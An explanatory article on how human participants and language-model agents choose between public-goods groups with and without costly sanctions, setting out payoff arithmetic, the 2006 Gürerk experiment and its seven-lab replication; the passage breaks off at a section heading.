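# Institutional choice in multi-agent systems: how agents choose between groups with and without sanctions

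## Public goods, sanctions and the choice of institution

Institutional choice is the choice of which rules to play under. Economists study it with groups of people, and computer scientists now also use groups of language models. In the usual experiment, participants share a project and choose between a group whose members can punish or reward each other and a group whose members cannot.

Petrol queues are a simple example of the problem behind the experiment. During the 1979 oil crisis, fuel allocation and price controls led to long queues at American petrol stations. All the drivers share an orderly queue and are better off with it, but each would get home sooner by cutting in while the others wait. If everybody cuts in, the queue dissolves and drivers get petrol no earlier on average. Some drivers did cut in. Others responded with shouting and fistfights, and somebody shot one queue-jumper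 dead. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, begin with this episode because the angry drivers had so little to gain. They would probably never meet the queue-jumper again, and a fight harms both sides.

Suppose the road had two stations, and at only one of them could drivers fine a queue-jumper, at some expense to themselves. Which station would drivers choose, and who would bear the expense of imposing the fines?

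### The public goods game and why giving declines

Economists study conflicts between individual and group interests in the laboratory with a public goods game. Each member of a group receives some tokens, often 20, and decides how many to put into a common pot and how many to keep. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members. The multiplier is larger than one, so the group earns most when everyone puts in everything. But it is smaller than the number of members, so a token in the pot returns only a fraction of a token to the member who put it in. Each member therefore earns most by keeping everything and taking a share of what the others put in.

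A free rider is a member who contributes little or nothing and takes an equal share. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the main study of language models in this game, defines free riding as contributing 5 tokens or fewer out of 20. The same conflict arises when agents take from a common stock instead of paying into one. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation of this kind, smaller language models used up the shared resource.

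If all players were rational and cared only about their own money, nobody would contribute. But in a survey of 12 experiments cited by Fehr and Gächter, average contributions began at 40 to 60 percent of the endowment. By the final period, 73 percent of the 1,042 players contributed nothing. This decline is one of the most reliable results in the field, although cooperation seldom disappears entirely, as Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) point out in *The stability of conditional cooperation*.

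The reason contributions fall over time is less settled. The dominant explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who give if they expect others to give. They tend to give slightly less than they expect from others, so contributions can fall towards zero even without committed free riders. Without sanctions, they also can respond to a free rider only by ceasing to give, which hurts the other contributors just as much.

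The rival explanation is that people begin confused and learn that giving lowers their own earnings. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because players normally see both their own earnings and what others contribute. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 participants in Lausanne. After each round, participants in some groups saw only their own earnings, while those in other groups saw only what their groupmates had given. Contributions fell by about 1.7 percentage points more per round among those who saw their earnings, as the learning explanation predicts.

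The results of Andreozzi and colleagues fit neither account neatly. They asked 134 participants, in each of ten periods of a two-player version of the dilemma, how they would respond to every possible move by the other player. Of those who began by matching the other player exactly, fewer than a third still favoured that strategy in the last five periods. Many had become unconditional defectors, and almost nobody moved the other way. So people's responses to the same move change during the game, not only their beliefs about their partners.

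A team led by Wang recently claimed that only 2.5 to 4 percent of its participants misunderstood the game, so confusion could not explain their giving. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that in one of that team's two experiments 74 percent got an established comprehension question wrong, even after passing a quiz on the incentives. This matters when comparing people with machines, because if some of the early generosity is a mistake, the human results depend on how well people understood the game as well as on their goodwill.

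### Sanctions, and who pays for them

A sanction is a punishment or reward that one group member gives another and that reduces the giver's own payoff. It can target one member, unlike refusing to contribute, which affects the whole group.

Fehr and Gächter ran the experiment that made costly punishment central to this research (published as Gächter and Fehr, 2000). They had 112 students play in groups of four, for ten periods with punishment and ten without. In the punishment periods, members saw each other's contributions and could then assign points to one another. Each point reduced the receiver's earnings from that period by a tenth and also cost the sender money. The instructions referred only to "points" and never mentioned punishment.

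A selfish player would never assign a punishment point in the last period, because it costs money and there is no future behaviour to influence. The other players can work this out, so the threat of punishment is not credible and contributions in that period should be zero. The same reasoning applies to the period before, and so on back to the start. Standard theory therefore predicts that adding punishment has no effect.

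Contributions were much higher with punishment than without it. In groups that stayed together, 82.5 percent of members gave their whole endowment in the final period with punishment, while 53 percent of the same people gave nothing in the final period without it. In groups that the experimenters reshuffled every period, average contributions ended at about 12 tokens with punishment and about 2 without. Contributions jumped or dropped as soon as the experimenters introduced or removed the punishment stage, before members had time to learn from experience in the new condition. Punishment points went mostly to members who gave less than the others' average, and members further below that average received more points.

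However, the reshuffled groups never settled on a common standard, and two of the ten stable groups stayed well short of full cooperation. Higher contributions also do not necessarily mean higher earnings, since punishment takes tokens from both the punisher and the punished. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, note that this cost can cancel or exceed the gains from cooperation in the short run. They add that punishment works only if members know enough about one another's behaviour and the fine is large enough relative to what it costs to impose. People also sometimes punish in revenge, or punish those who cooperate.

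When one member pays to punish a free rider and the free rider starts contributing, everyone in the group gains, including members who paid nothing towards the punishment. Enforcement is therefore itself a public good, and members can free ride on it. A second-order free rider contributes to the common project but leaves the cost of enforcement to others. Such a member is hard to resent, having met every requirement of the original game. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how cooperators who do not punish do better than those who do, because they avoid this cost, and gradually displace them until too few punishers remain to hold off ordinary free riders.

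How serious this problem is depends partly on how the group organises enforcement. In peer punishment, individual members decide whom to punish after seeing who contributed, and pay for it themselves. In pool punishment, members fund in advance a common authority that punishes on their behalf. Traulsen and colleagues compare pool punishment to a tax-funded police force, and observe that commuters hardly ever assault fare-dodgers themselves.

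Peer punishment costs nothing when everybody behaves, and more with each person punished, whereas pool punishment, such as a police force, costs the same whether or not there is anyone to catch. Pool punishment doesn't remove the second-order problem, because a member can refuse to pay the tax and still enjoy the order. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015) make this point about real police and courts in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*. But pool punishment does make the refusal easier to spot, because an unpaid tax shows at once, while under peer punishment nobody can tell who would punish if the group has no free riders. Some groups also fine members who contribute but do not pay for enforcement, which is called second-order punishment.

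### Choosing the rules

An institution here is a set of rules that players act under. In Fehr and Gächter's study, the experimenters decided when the students could punish each other. With institutional choice, the players make that decision themselves.

In the version most relevant here, agents choose between two groups. Members of the sanctioning institution (SI) can punish and reward one another after seeing contributions. Members of the sanction-free institution (SFI) play the same public goods game without these options. Members of both groups face a two-level dilemma because they decide how much to contribute and also whether to live under enforcement and give up some of their own payoff to support it. Joining the SI does not oblige anyone to punish, so second-order free riders can join too.

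*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of institutional choice outside the laboratory. Buyers and sellers can choose online platforms where their trading partners rate them. States can join the International Criminal Court or the United Nations climate convention, and so accept penalties if they break their commitments. They can also leave, as the United States temporarily left the Paris Agreement.

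Experimenters let people choose in two main ways, the first of which is to let them move between groups. Lo Iacono and colleagues used a design that repeats a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. Every round, each participant sees the average contributions and earnings in the SI and the SFI, then picks one. The choice binds only the person who makes it. A free rider who dislikes punishment can leave, but will gain little from others' contributions if the contributors have all gone to the other group.

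Instead of moving between groups, people can vote on a rule that then binds everyone, including those who voted against it, and nobody can avoid it by leaving. They cannot watch a neighbouring group to see how the rejected rule would have worked, so they can compare the two only if their own group has already tried both. People who can move join whichever group looks better at the time, while the result of a vote depends on what people expect of a rule before they live under it and on what the majority wants to avoid.

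### How a language model plays

An experimenter can make a language model a player in a game by describing the game to it in text. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues send each agent a prompt for every decision: which institution to join, how much to contribute and, in the sanctioning institution (SI), whom to punish or reward. The prompt explains the rules and payoffs, and lists the agent's earnings so far, its own actions and stated reasons over the last five rounds, and what the other agents did. The agent replies in a fixed format with brief reasoning and a decision, such as "SI", "SFI" (the sanction-free institution) or a number of tokens, which the program carries out.

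The model's parameters stay fixed throughout the game, so an agent can adapt only to what its prompt contains. The prompt describes the last five rounds, and earlier rounds are reflected only in a running total. Agents cannot send each other messages, and the program renumbers them every round, so an agent can react to the group's behaviour but cannot favour or retaliate against a particular member for what it did in earlier rounds.

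Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave the agents no goal and no hint about what they ought to do. But they used the term "public goods game" in the first sentence of the prompt, named one group the "Sanctioning Institution", and asked for "punishments" and "rewards". Fehr and Gächter's participants read only about a project and points. A model whose training data included the textbook game may recognise it from the prompt's first sentence. Fehr and Gächter's students were recruited from outside economics, and most of them probably could not have recognised the game.

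The study divides its models into reasoning models, which are language models trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and traditional models, which lack this training. The reasoning models are OpenAI's o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini, with o3-mini tested at low, medium and high reasoning settings. The traditional models are DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. Traditional models also give reasons for their choices, because the prompt asks every model to do so. The two groups differ in their training and in the length of their reasoning. All the runs took place between January and March 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

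People who study these games disagree about where the choice leads. Some expect free choice to lead to sanctioning, because agents who can compare the groups will join the one where cooperation holds and earnings are higher. Others expect agents to move away from enforcement, because they would rather avoid the cost of punishing and the risk of being punished, even when sanctions would benefit the whole group. Still others think agents should not have the choice, and that whoever deploys them should design the institution they work under.

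## The two-level dilemma worked out in numbers

Whether an agent benefits from joining the sanctioning institution (SI) depends on a few numbers, which are nearly the same for people and for language models. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) gives the full rules of the 2006 experiment that Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated, the participants' instructions, and a theoretical analysis. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues kept the token values but had 7 agents play for 15 rounds, compared with 12 members and 30 rounds in the human groups.

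### The payoff rules

After choosing an institution, each agent has 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and the multiplier on the pot is 1.6. If $n$ agents have joined and agent $i$ contributes $c_i$, then agent $i$ earns

$$20 - c_i + \frac{1.6}{n}\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n)$$

from the contribution stage. Each institution has its own pot, so an agent in the sanction-free institution (SFI) gets nothing from what SI members contribute, and $n$ changes as agents move.

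Everyone then receives another 20 tokens. SI members see what the others contributed and can spend these tokens on one another. A reward token costs the giver 1 and adds 1 to the receiver's payoff. A punishment token costs the giver 1 and takes 3 from the receiver. An SI member therefore earns

$$20 - \text{tokens given} + \text{rewards received} - 3 \times \text{punishments received}$$

from the sanctioning stage. Punishment can push a payoff well below zero, so the experimenters gave each participant 1,000 tokens at the start to make bankruptcy unlikely.

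SFI members keep the second 20 tokens. Otherwise, as Gürerk points out, people might choose the SI for the extra tokens. The instructions for people state that every participant gets the second 20. The language-model prompts are less clear. SFI agents did receive the tokens, and the payoffs in the agents' histories include them. But an alternative prompt, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wrote to check whether wording mattered, mentions the second 20 only for SI members. In the first round, before it had seen any payoffs, an agent that read this prompt literally could have overvalued the SI by 20 tokens.

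In an example from the language-model study, two agents in the SI contribute 20 tokens between them. The multiplier turns these into 32, so each agent receives 16. The agent that contributed 15 has 5 + 16 = 21 tokens after the contribution stage. It then gives one sanction token, receives one reward token, and finishes with 41. The other agent must have contributed 5, so it had 31 tokens after the contribution stage, ten more than its partner.

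### What a free rider gains, and what it takes to deter one

A contributed token returns $1.6/n$ to the agent who gave it, which is 0.23 tokens in a group of seven and 0.13 in a group of twelve. An agent who withholds all 20 tokens therefore gains

$$20\left(1 - \frac{1.6}{n}\right)$$

compared with contributing them. By this formula the gain is 15.4 tokens for $n = 7$ and 17.3 for $n = 12$, and it is the same whatever the other members do.

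In a group of seven, five punishment tokens remove 15 from a free rider's payoff, slightly less than the gain from free riding. Six tokens remove 18, which is enough at either group size. (This threshold follows from the payoff rules; neither study states it.) The six tokens can come from any combination of members, so in a group of seven, one token from each of the others is enough. Seven tokens are enough in a group of any size, because they remove 21 and a free rider can never gain more than 20.

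However, punishment can make free riding unprofitable and still leave the free rider with the highest earnings in its group. Suppose six members of a group of seven contribute everything, the seventh contributes nothing, and each of the six gives it one punishment token. The free rider ends the round with 49.4 tokens, less than the 52 it would have earned by contributing, but the six who punished it have only 46.4 each. An agent that compares its earnings with what it would have earned by contributing should start to contribute, while one that copies the top earner of the round will learn to free ride. This could matter for language models, since the sample history that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues print includes the agent's rank in each round.

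Rewards can also make contributing worthwhile, but at this exchange rate they take many more tokens than punishment. In a group of seven, contributing pays better only if a contributor receives at least 16 more reward tokens than a free rider. If all seven contribute and each gives and receives 16, the rewards cancel out and everyone earns 52. But a member who contributes and receives 16 without giving any rewards earns 68, and this temptation recurs every round. A threat of punishment, by contrast, requires no spending while everyone contributes.

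### An agent alone in an institution

The dilemma disappears when an institution has only one member, because that agent has nobody to free ride on and gets back the whole multiplied pot. Each token it contributes returns 1.6 tokens, so it does best by contributing all 20, which earns it 32 tokens in the contribution stage and 52 in total.

In the 2006 experiment, a participant alone in an institution could not profit by contributing, because they had no decisions to make and received 20 tokens for each stage, or 40 in total. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe no such rule, so their agents could contribute alone and earn the 32 tokens. In round 14, an agent running on o1-preview calculated that it would earn 52 tokens if it were the only one in the SI. It also claimed that contributing everything was best whatever the others did, which is wrong because with even one other member, a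 contributed token returns only 0.80 to the contributor.

The two versions also differ in what agents know when they contribute. People learned how many participants had joined each institution that round. The contribution prompt for language models includes the agent's own institution but not the current round's headcounts, so an agent has to guess from earlier rounds whether it is alone in its institution.

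This small difference in the rules changes the theory. In the human game, nobody gains by moving alone into an empty institution, and Gürerk relies on this when he shows that a population can settle entirely in one of the two. In the language-model game, an agent earning 40 among free riders could move to the empty institution and earn 52. Only one agent at a time can do this, because two agents who move in the same round face a dilemma again.

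### Who pays for enforcement

Suppose one member pays 6 tokens to give a free rider six punishment tokens, and the free rider contributes all 20 of its tokens from the next round on. Those 20 tokens become 32 in the pot, so the punisher receives an extra $32/n$ tokens each round, or 4.6 in a group of seven and 2.7 in a group of twelve. It recovers the 6 tokens after two rounds in the smaller group and three in the larger one.

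The group as a whole recovers its loss after two rounds at any size, because the punishment destroys 24 tokens (6 from the enforcer and 18 from the free rider) and a new full contributor adds 12 tokens a round to the group's earnings. Most of that benefit goes to members who did not punish. A second-order free rider receives the same 4.6 or 2.7 tokens a round as the enforcer but pays nothing for the punishment, so it gains from the first round.

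Sharing the cost of sanctions would help a great deal. In a group of seven, each of the six contributors could spend one token on sanctioning the free rider and get 4.6 back the next round. But the members choose their sanctions at the same time and cannot talk, so together they may spend three tokens, which is too few to deter the free rider, or fifteen, which is more than they need.

An enforcer can also gain by driving the free rider out. When a free rider leaves, the contributors divide the same pot among fewer people. If everyone else contributes fully, this raises each remaining member's earnings by exactly as much as if the free rider had started contributing fully. An enforcer that doesn't care what happens to the free rider would be equally happy with either outcome.

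Group size affects all these quantities. Gürerk lists the return per token for each group size from 2 to 12; the other figures below are calculated from the payoff rules. The last column is for an enforcer who pays the whole cost of deterrence.

| Members | Return per token contributed | Gain from withholding 20 | Punishment tokens to deter it | Each member's gain per round from one more full contributor | Rounds for a lone enforcer to recover the cost |
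|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 2 | 16.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 12.0 | 5 | 8.0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 15.4 | 6 | 4.6 | 2 |
| 12 | 0.13 | 17.3 | 6 | 2.7 | 3 |

The experimenters kept the multiplier at 1.6 for every group size, so full cooperation always earns 52 and a large institution is as productive as a small one. However, the individual return on a contribution shrinks as members join. Gürerk notes that the design therefore makes cooperation harder in large groups than in small ones. Each newcomer to a successful SI slightly increases the temptation to free ride and reduces what a lone enforcer gets back, but a larger SI also has more members who could share the cost of punishing. Seven language-model agents in one institution face a somewhat easier problem than twelve people do.

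### Working backwards from the last round

The enforcer recovers its cost only if the free rider changes its behaviour, and the free rider has reason to change only if it expects more punishment. If players care only about their own tokens, the free rider has no reason to expect more.

As with Fehr and Gächter's students, a self-interested player gains nothing by punishing in the final round, so no such player punishes then or in any earlier round. Nor does anyone give rewards, which also cost the giver 1 and bring no gain. With no sanctions to expect, nobody contributes, and each player keeps 20 tokens from each stage, for a total of 40 in both the SFI and the SI. Self-interested players are therefore indifferent between the institutions.

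Standard theory thus gives no reason for agents to migrate to the SI, and no reason for them to avoid it either. Any consistent preference has to come from something the argument leaves out. (In the language-model game there is one small exception, the 52 tokens available to an agent on its own.)

The argument also requires everyone to know which round is last. The human participants knew this from their instructions, which specified 30 rounds. The prompts in the language-model study give the current round number but not the total, so the agents had no known last round to work backwards from.

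### If some members punish anyway

When the end is unknown, self-interested players can sometimes sustain cooperation without sanctions. For example, the members of an SFI might all contribute everything until somebody withholds, and then never contribute again. In a group of seven, a member who withholds gains 15.4 tokens once but loses 12 in each later round, earning 40 instead of 52. Withholding does not pay if the member expects at least 1.3 further rounds on average, or 1.4 in a group of twelve. (This is a textbook argument applied to the present numbers, not a result from the experiments.) So if a language model has no information about when the game ends, self-interest alone does not imply that it should free ride. Nor does self-interest alone imply that it should contribute, because if all members expect the others to contribute nothing, each does best to contribute nothing too.

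Free movement weakens this kind of threat. A member who has just ruined one group can join the other next round, where nobody will recognise it because the experimenters shuffle the players' labels. Punishment tokens reach the free rider in the same round, before it can leave, which gives the SI an advantage over an agreement among SFI members to stop giving.

Some players might also punish because they dislike unfairness. Gürerk analyses this possibility with a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which people are less satisfied when others earn more than they do and, usually to a lesser degree, when others earn less. He applies it to an institution that allows only punishment, where spending 1 token again removes 3.

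The first question is whether such a player contributes when everyone else does. Putting a token in the pot costs 1, returns $1.6/n$, and reduces the player's discomfort at being ahead of the others. If $\beta$ is the weight on that discomfort, the player contributes when $1.6/n + \beta$ is at least 1. This requires a $\beta$ of 0.77 in a group of seven and 0.87 in a group of twelve, which means that the player would be almost willing to throw away a token to avoid being one token ahead. Fehr and Schmidt's highest estimate of $\beta$ is 0.6. On those figures, nobody in a group of five or more would contribute out of this motive, so Gürerk also used a higher value, citing later measurements.

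The motive for punishing is envy of the free rider. An enforcer who spends one token takes three from the free rider, which narrows the gap between them by two. But the enforcer also falls one token behind each member who contributed and did not punish. One such bystander still leaves the enforcer better off on balance, but two cancel the benefit exactly. Punishment is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than three members, counting the free rider, refuse to punish, however many enforcers there are. Gürerk remarks that even thousands of players with a strong dislike of being behind could not handle three free riders.

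When fairness does lead to punishment, the punishment is heavy enough to deter free riding. Enforcers in the model punish a free rider until he earns no more than they do. With six enforcers and one complete free rider, the punishment totals about seven tokens, and six would be enough to deter him (arithmetic from Gürerk's formula). But it is hard to find enough enforcers. Using the higher value for $\beta$, Gürerk calculates the probability that a randomly assembled punishment group could sustain cooperation as 91 percent for two members, 20 percent for four, and 0.03 percent for twelve. He also simulated a million populations of twelve using Fehr and Schmidt's original estimates. With six players in each institution, 95 percent of draws met the conditions for nobody to contribute in either institution.

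Adding fairness to the theory makes a cooperative SI possible, but a large one is still unlikely. This pessimistic result depends largely on the model's assumption that enforcers resent bystanders as much as free riders. The limit of three would not apply to people who are angry at free riders in particular, or who punish because others in the group do.

### What free riders in the SFI live on

A free rider in the SFI contributes nothing and earns 40 tokens plus 1.6 times the average contribution there. This payoff can be very high at first, but contributors can leave, which lowers the average and the free rider's earnings.

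Suppose all twelve members of a population start in the SFI, and that six contribute everything and six contribute nothing. The contributors then leave for the SI while the free riders stay. Arithmetic from the payoff rule gives the following earnings in the SFI:

| Contributors still in the SFI | Free riders in the SFI | A free rider earns | A contributor earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 56.0 | 36.0 |
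| 4 | 6 | 52.8 | 32.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 50.7 | 30.7 |
| 1 | 6 | 44.6 | 24.6 |
| 0 | 6 | 40.0 | – |

Each departure lowers the earnings of everyone who stays, and the remaining contributors earn the least, so they have more and more reason to follow. Two or more contributors in the SI can earn 52 each, as long as nobody there free rides or is punished. Free riding in the SFI earns more than this only while the average contribution there is above 7.5 tokens. Below that, even an agent that cares only about its own earnings would rather contribute in such an SI than free ride in the SFI.

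An agent would earn even more by free riding in the SI if nobody there punished. If it joins six full contributors who never punish, it earns 67.4 tokens, and each contributor's earnings drop from 52 to 47.4. Moving would then bring the contributors no lasting gain, because free riders could follow them. If free riding would draw six punishment tokens, the newcomer does best to contribute. So the movement of contributors can drain the SFI by itself, but the SI needs members who are willing to punish to protect it from free riders.

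### What punishment costs the group

To compare the institutions as a whole, add up everyone's earnings and divide by the number of members. In the contribution stage, the average member keeps 20 tokens less the mean contribution and gets back 1.6 times the mean contribution. That leaves 20 tokens plus 0.6 for each token in the mean contribution. In the sanctioning stage, the average member starts with another 20. A reward token moves one token from giver to receiver and leaves the total unchanged. A punishment token takes 1 from the giver and 3 from the receiver, so the group loses 4. Writing $C$ for the mean contribution and $P$ for the mean number of punishment tokens given per member,

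$$\text{mean payoff} = 40 + 0.6\,C - 4\,P$$

Neither study states this identity, but it follows from their payoff rules. In the first round of the 2006 experiment, SFI members contributed 7.3 tokens and earned 44.4 on average, which fits the identity. It doesn't depend on group size, so it holds for an institution of any size and for a whole population divided between the two institutions, whether its members are people or language models.

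In the two benchmarks that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use, each member earns 52 tokens if everybody contributes everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes or punishes. Full cooperation therefore gains each member 12 tokens. Punishment can also leave a group below the 40-token benchmark. With no contributions and one punishment token per member, the average falls to 36.

In the group of seven with one free rider and six punishment tokens, the mean contribution is 17.1 and the mean punishment is 0.86 tokens per member. The average payoff is 46.9, compared with 50.3 without the punishment. Disciplining one person in a single round therefore costs an average of 3.4 tokens per member, which makes sense only as an investment in later rounds.

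The same formula gives the break-even point. An extra token of contribution is worth 0.6 to the average member and a punishment token costs 4, so sanctions raise welfare only if they use fewer than 0.6 / 4 = 0.15 punishment tokens per extra token contributed. If SI members contribute 10 tokens more than SFI members, the SI breaks even at 1.5 punishment tokens per member per round. At the largest possible difference, 20 tokens, it breaks even at 3. Rewards don't appear in the formula, so they raise welfare only if they increase contributions.

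The break-even point applies to a single round, but members of an institution can lose tokens early and make up for it later. Suppose SI members contribute no more than SFI members for the first five rounds and each give two punishment tokens per round. They lose 8 tokens a round, or 40 in all. If they then contribute 15 tokens more than SFI members and never punish again, they gain 9 a round and recover the loss by round 10. That would leave 20 rounds in which to profit for people playing 30 rounds, and five for language-model agents playing 15.

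## The case that free choice leads to sanctioning: people who move between groups

The optimistic view of institutional choice assumes that an institution that loses tokens early can still attract members if people stay long enough to see the later gains. On this view, most people are wary at first of a group whose members can fine them, but a few join, contribute a lot, and punish those who don't. Everyone can see the results in both groups, and once members of the sanctioning institution (SI) earn more than members of the sanction-free institution (SFI), people move to the SI for the money. They then contribute, because free riding there no longer pays.

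Gürerk objects to a simpler version of the argument, in which the cooperating group must win because rational people choose whichever group earns more. The objection is that this replaces the question of why people cooperate with the question of why they punish. Cooperation in the SI depends on members who punish and so earn less than second-order free riders. Free movement adds to their burden, because a successful group keeps receiving newcomers who learned to free ride elsewhere. Free choice therefore leads to sanctioning only if enough people join early, punish at a loss, and keep punishing as the group grows.

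### The 2006 experiment

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach looked for such people in an experiment published in *Science* in 2006. Eighty-four people played in seven groups of 12 for 30 rounds, choosing between the SI and the SFI at the start of each round. After each round, participants saw what every other player in both institutions had contributed and earned, but not who the players were.

In the first round, only 36.9 percent of participants chose the sanctioning institution (SI) over the sanction-free institution (SFI). Lo Iacono and colleagues, who restate the results, report that SI members contributed more than SFI members (13.0 tokens against 7.2) but earned less (39.2 against 44.3). By the last round, 92.9 percent were in the SI. SI members then contributed 19.3 tokens and earned 51.4, just short of the maximum of 52, while SFI members contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

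Gürerk's thesis gives slightly different averages for the same experiment, including first-round earnings of 38.1 in the SI and last-round contributions of zero in the SFI. Only six people remained in the SFI by the last round, so its figures for that round are based on very few decisions.

The welfare identity from the previous section lets us estimate punishment from these earnings. With contributions of 13.0 tokens and no punishment, SI members would have earned 47.8 tokens in the first round. They earned 8.6 less, and each punishment token costs the group 4, so they must have given about 2.1 punishment tokens per member. In the last round, they earned only 0.2 tokens less than they would have without punishment, which implies about 0.05 punishment tokens per member, or one for every 20 people.

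### How a minority changed the group

Gürerk reports that almost half of the people who chose the SI in the first round contributed at least 15 tokens, compared with 11 percent of those in the SFI. Nearly three quarters of the high contributors in the SI also punished low contributors immediately. They were only 13 percent of all participants, but they punished heavily. In that round, a free rider earned 30.2 tokens in the SI and 49.7 in the SFI.

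Anyone who copied the top earners at this point would have become a free rider in the SFI, and in round 2 more people did become free riders there. But as the number of contributors in the SFI fell, its free riders earned less and less. From round 5, a high contributor in the SI earned more than a free rider in the SFI, and by round 10 SI members were contributing about 90 percent of their tokens.

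Most people changed their behaviour as soon as they switched institutions. About 80 percent of those who moved from the sanction-free institution (SFI) to the sanctioning institution (SI) raised their contribution, and 27 percent went from giving nothing to giving everything. Of those who moved the other way, 71 percent reduced their contribution. So cooperation in the SI can't be explained only by its attracting people who would have cooperated anywhere.

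It is harder to explain why newcomers also punished, since they could have left enforcement to others. Sixty-three percent of participants always punished immediately after moving into the sanctioning institution (SI). Gürerk interprets this as newcomers conforming to the custom they found there.

Punishing also became cheaper as free riding declined and more members shared the cost. This shrank the advantage of second-order free riders, who contributed but did not punish. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7 percent as much as those who did not. Still, punishers remained a minority. Gürerk reports about 40 percent in the last 20 rounds, while Lo Iacono and colleagues report 22 percent of high contributors across the whole experiment.

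Rewards played little part in this process. Members contributed about 0.44 tokens more in the next round for each punishment token they received, whereas reward tokens had no detectable effect. Gürerk suggests that people may have taken a reward as a sign that they had given more than others expected. In a follow-up, he replaced the alternative to the SFI with a group that allowed only rewards. Members of the reward group cooperated fairly well at first, but their contributions then fell to low levels.

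The effect of punishment on the person punished is also small compared with its cost. An extra 0.44 tokens in the pot is worth 0.27 tokens a round to the group, while the punishment token costs the group 4. If the only benefit were the change in that member's contributions, it would take 15 rounds to cover the cost (arithmetic from the welfare identity). Most of the benefit therefore probably came from people who contributed because they had seen what happened to free riders, including newcomers who had watched from the SFI.

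### The replication in seven European labs

The 2006 study had only seven groups, so one strongly contrary group could have made its result statistically insignificant. Lo Iacono and colleagues therefore ran 12 groups of 12 people in each of seven labs, 1,008 people in all. They used the original software and instructions, translated where necessary, and the same token values.

A lab counted as a successful replication only if its last round met three criteria, which the researchers registered before collecting data. First, most members had to be in the SI in significantly more than half of the lab's groups, and at least 75 percent of the lab's participants had to be there overall. Second, SI members had to contribute significantly more than SFI members. Third, SI members had to earn significantly more.

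Five of the seven labs met all three criteria. The table gives the results of Lo Iacono and colleagues, together with the amount of punishment that the welfare identity implies.

| Lab | In SI, first round | In SI, last round | Last-round contribution, SI / SFI | Last-round earnings, SI / SFI | Implied punishment tokens per SI member, last round | All criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2006) | 36.9% | 92.9% | 19.3 / 3.2 | 51.4 / 41.9 | under 0.1 | – |
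| Bologna | 59.0% | 81.3% | 16.1 / 3.0 | 48.0 / 41.8 | 0.4 | yes |
| Nuremberg | 54.9% | 88.2% | 18.9 / 3.4 | 50.6 / 42.0 | 0.2 | yes |
| Oxford | 56.9% | 63.9% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 | 1.5 | no |
| Utrecht | 56.3% | 91.7% | 18.2 / 2.1 | 49.1 / 41.3 | 0.5 | yes |
| Valencia | 68.8% | 91.7% | 10.7 / 1.3 | 45.3 / 40.8 | 0.3 | yes |
| Warsaw | 52.8% | 83.3% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 | 1.3 | no |
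| Zurich | 60.4% | 96.5% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 | 0.4 | yes |

Members of the sanctioning institution contributed significantly more than members of the sanction-free institution in every lab. Oxford and Warsaw fell short because members there were still punishing one another heavily in round 30.

In Oxford, SI members contributed 12.2 tokens more than SFI members. This earned each of them 7.3 tokens, but punishment cost them 6.0, so they ended only 1.3 tokens ahead, not a significant difference. Participants had little to gain from moving, which may be why the SI's share of them rose only from 56.9 to 63.9 percent. Oxford missed the membership criterion as well.

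Warsaw met the membership criterion, and contributions there were nearly as high as in the original experiment. But punishment consumed 5.0 of the 9.4 tokens that each SI member gained from those contributions. The remaining advantage of 4.4 tokens was about as large as Valencia's but was not significant, so it must have been less consistent across Warsaw's 12 groups.

Punishment in the last round cannot raise later earnings, so comparing groups on that round alone disadvantages a group that is still punishing. Over all the rounds after the fifth, SI members in both Oxford and Warsaw earned about 3 tokens more per round than SFI members, and both differences were significant. The results from the two labs therefore give weaker support to the optimistic view, but they don't contradict it.

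Valencia passed all three tests but comes closer to an exception in one respect. Nine in ten participants ended in the SI, but they contributed only about half of their tokens. Before round 10, SI members earned 37.3 tokens a round, compared with 41.8 in the SFI. After round 10, they earned 44.2, compared with 40.7. At those rates, the average SI member would not have made up the early losses until after round 20. In a game half as long, most of them would have earned less by joining the SI.

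### Were people reluctant to begin with?

The replication cast doubt on the claim that people are initially averse to sanctions. In the 2006 experiment, 63 percent of participants began in the institution without sanctions. In the replication, more than half began in the institution with sanctions in every lab, and this preference was statistically significant in Valencia and Zurich.

The early losses did replicate in all seven labs, where SI members earned significantly less than SFI members in the first round. They also gave more punishment than in 2006, between 2.4 and 3.3 tokens per member when calculated from the welfare identity. Many participants thus joined the SI without reluctance, had a bad start there, and stayed or came back. This is compatible with learning from results, but it means that the final majorities resulted partly from where people started and partly from migration.

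Gürerk also tested whether information could reduce participants' reluctance to join the group with sanctions. He repeated a version of the experiment in which that group could punish but not reward, and gave new participants a record of how earlier sessions had gone. They were significantly less reluctant to join, reached full cooperation sooner, and spent less on punishing. Some of the original reluctance therefore probably arose because participants didn't foresee the results, rather than because they disliked sanctions.

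In a related experiment by Gürerk, team leaders who chose between rewarding and punishing their teammates showed a similar change of mind. Almost all of them preferred rewards at first, but most ended up choosing punishment. Teams under punishment kept contributing, while cooperation broke down in the rewarded teams.

### The rules or the people who choose them

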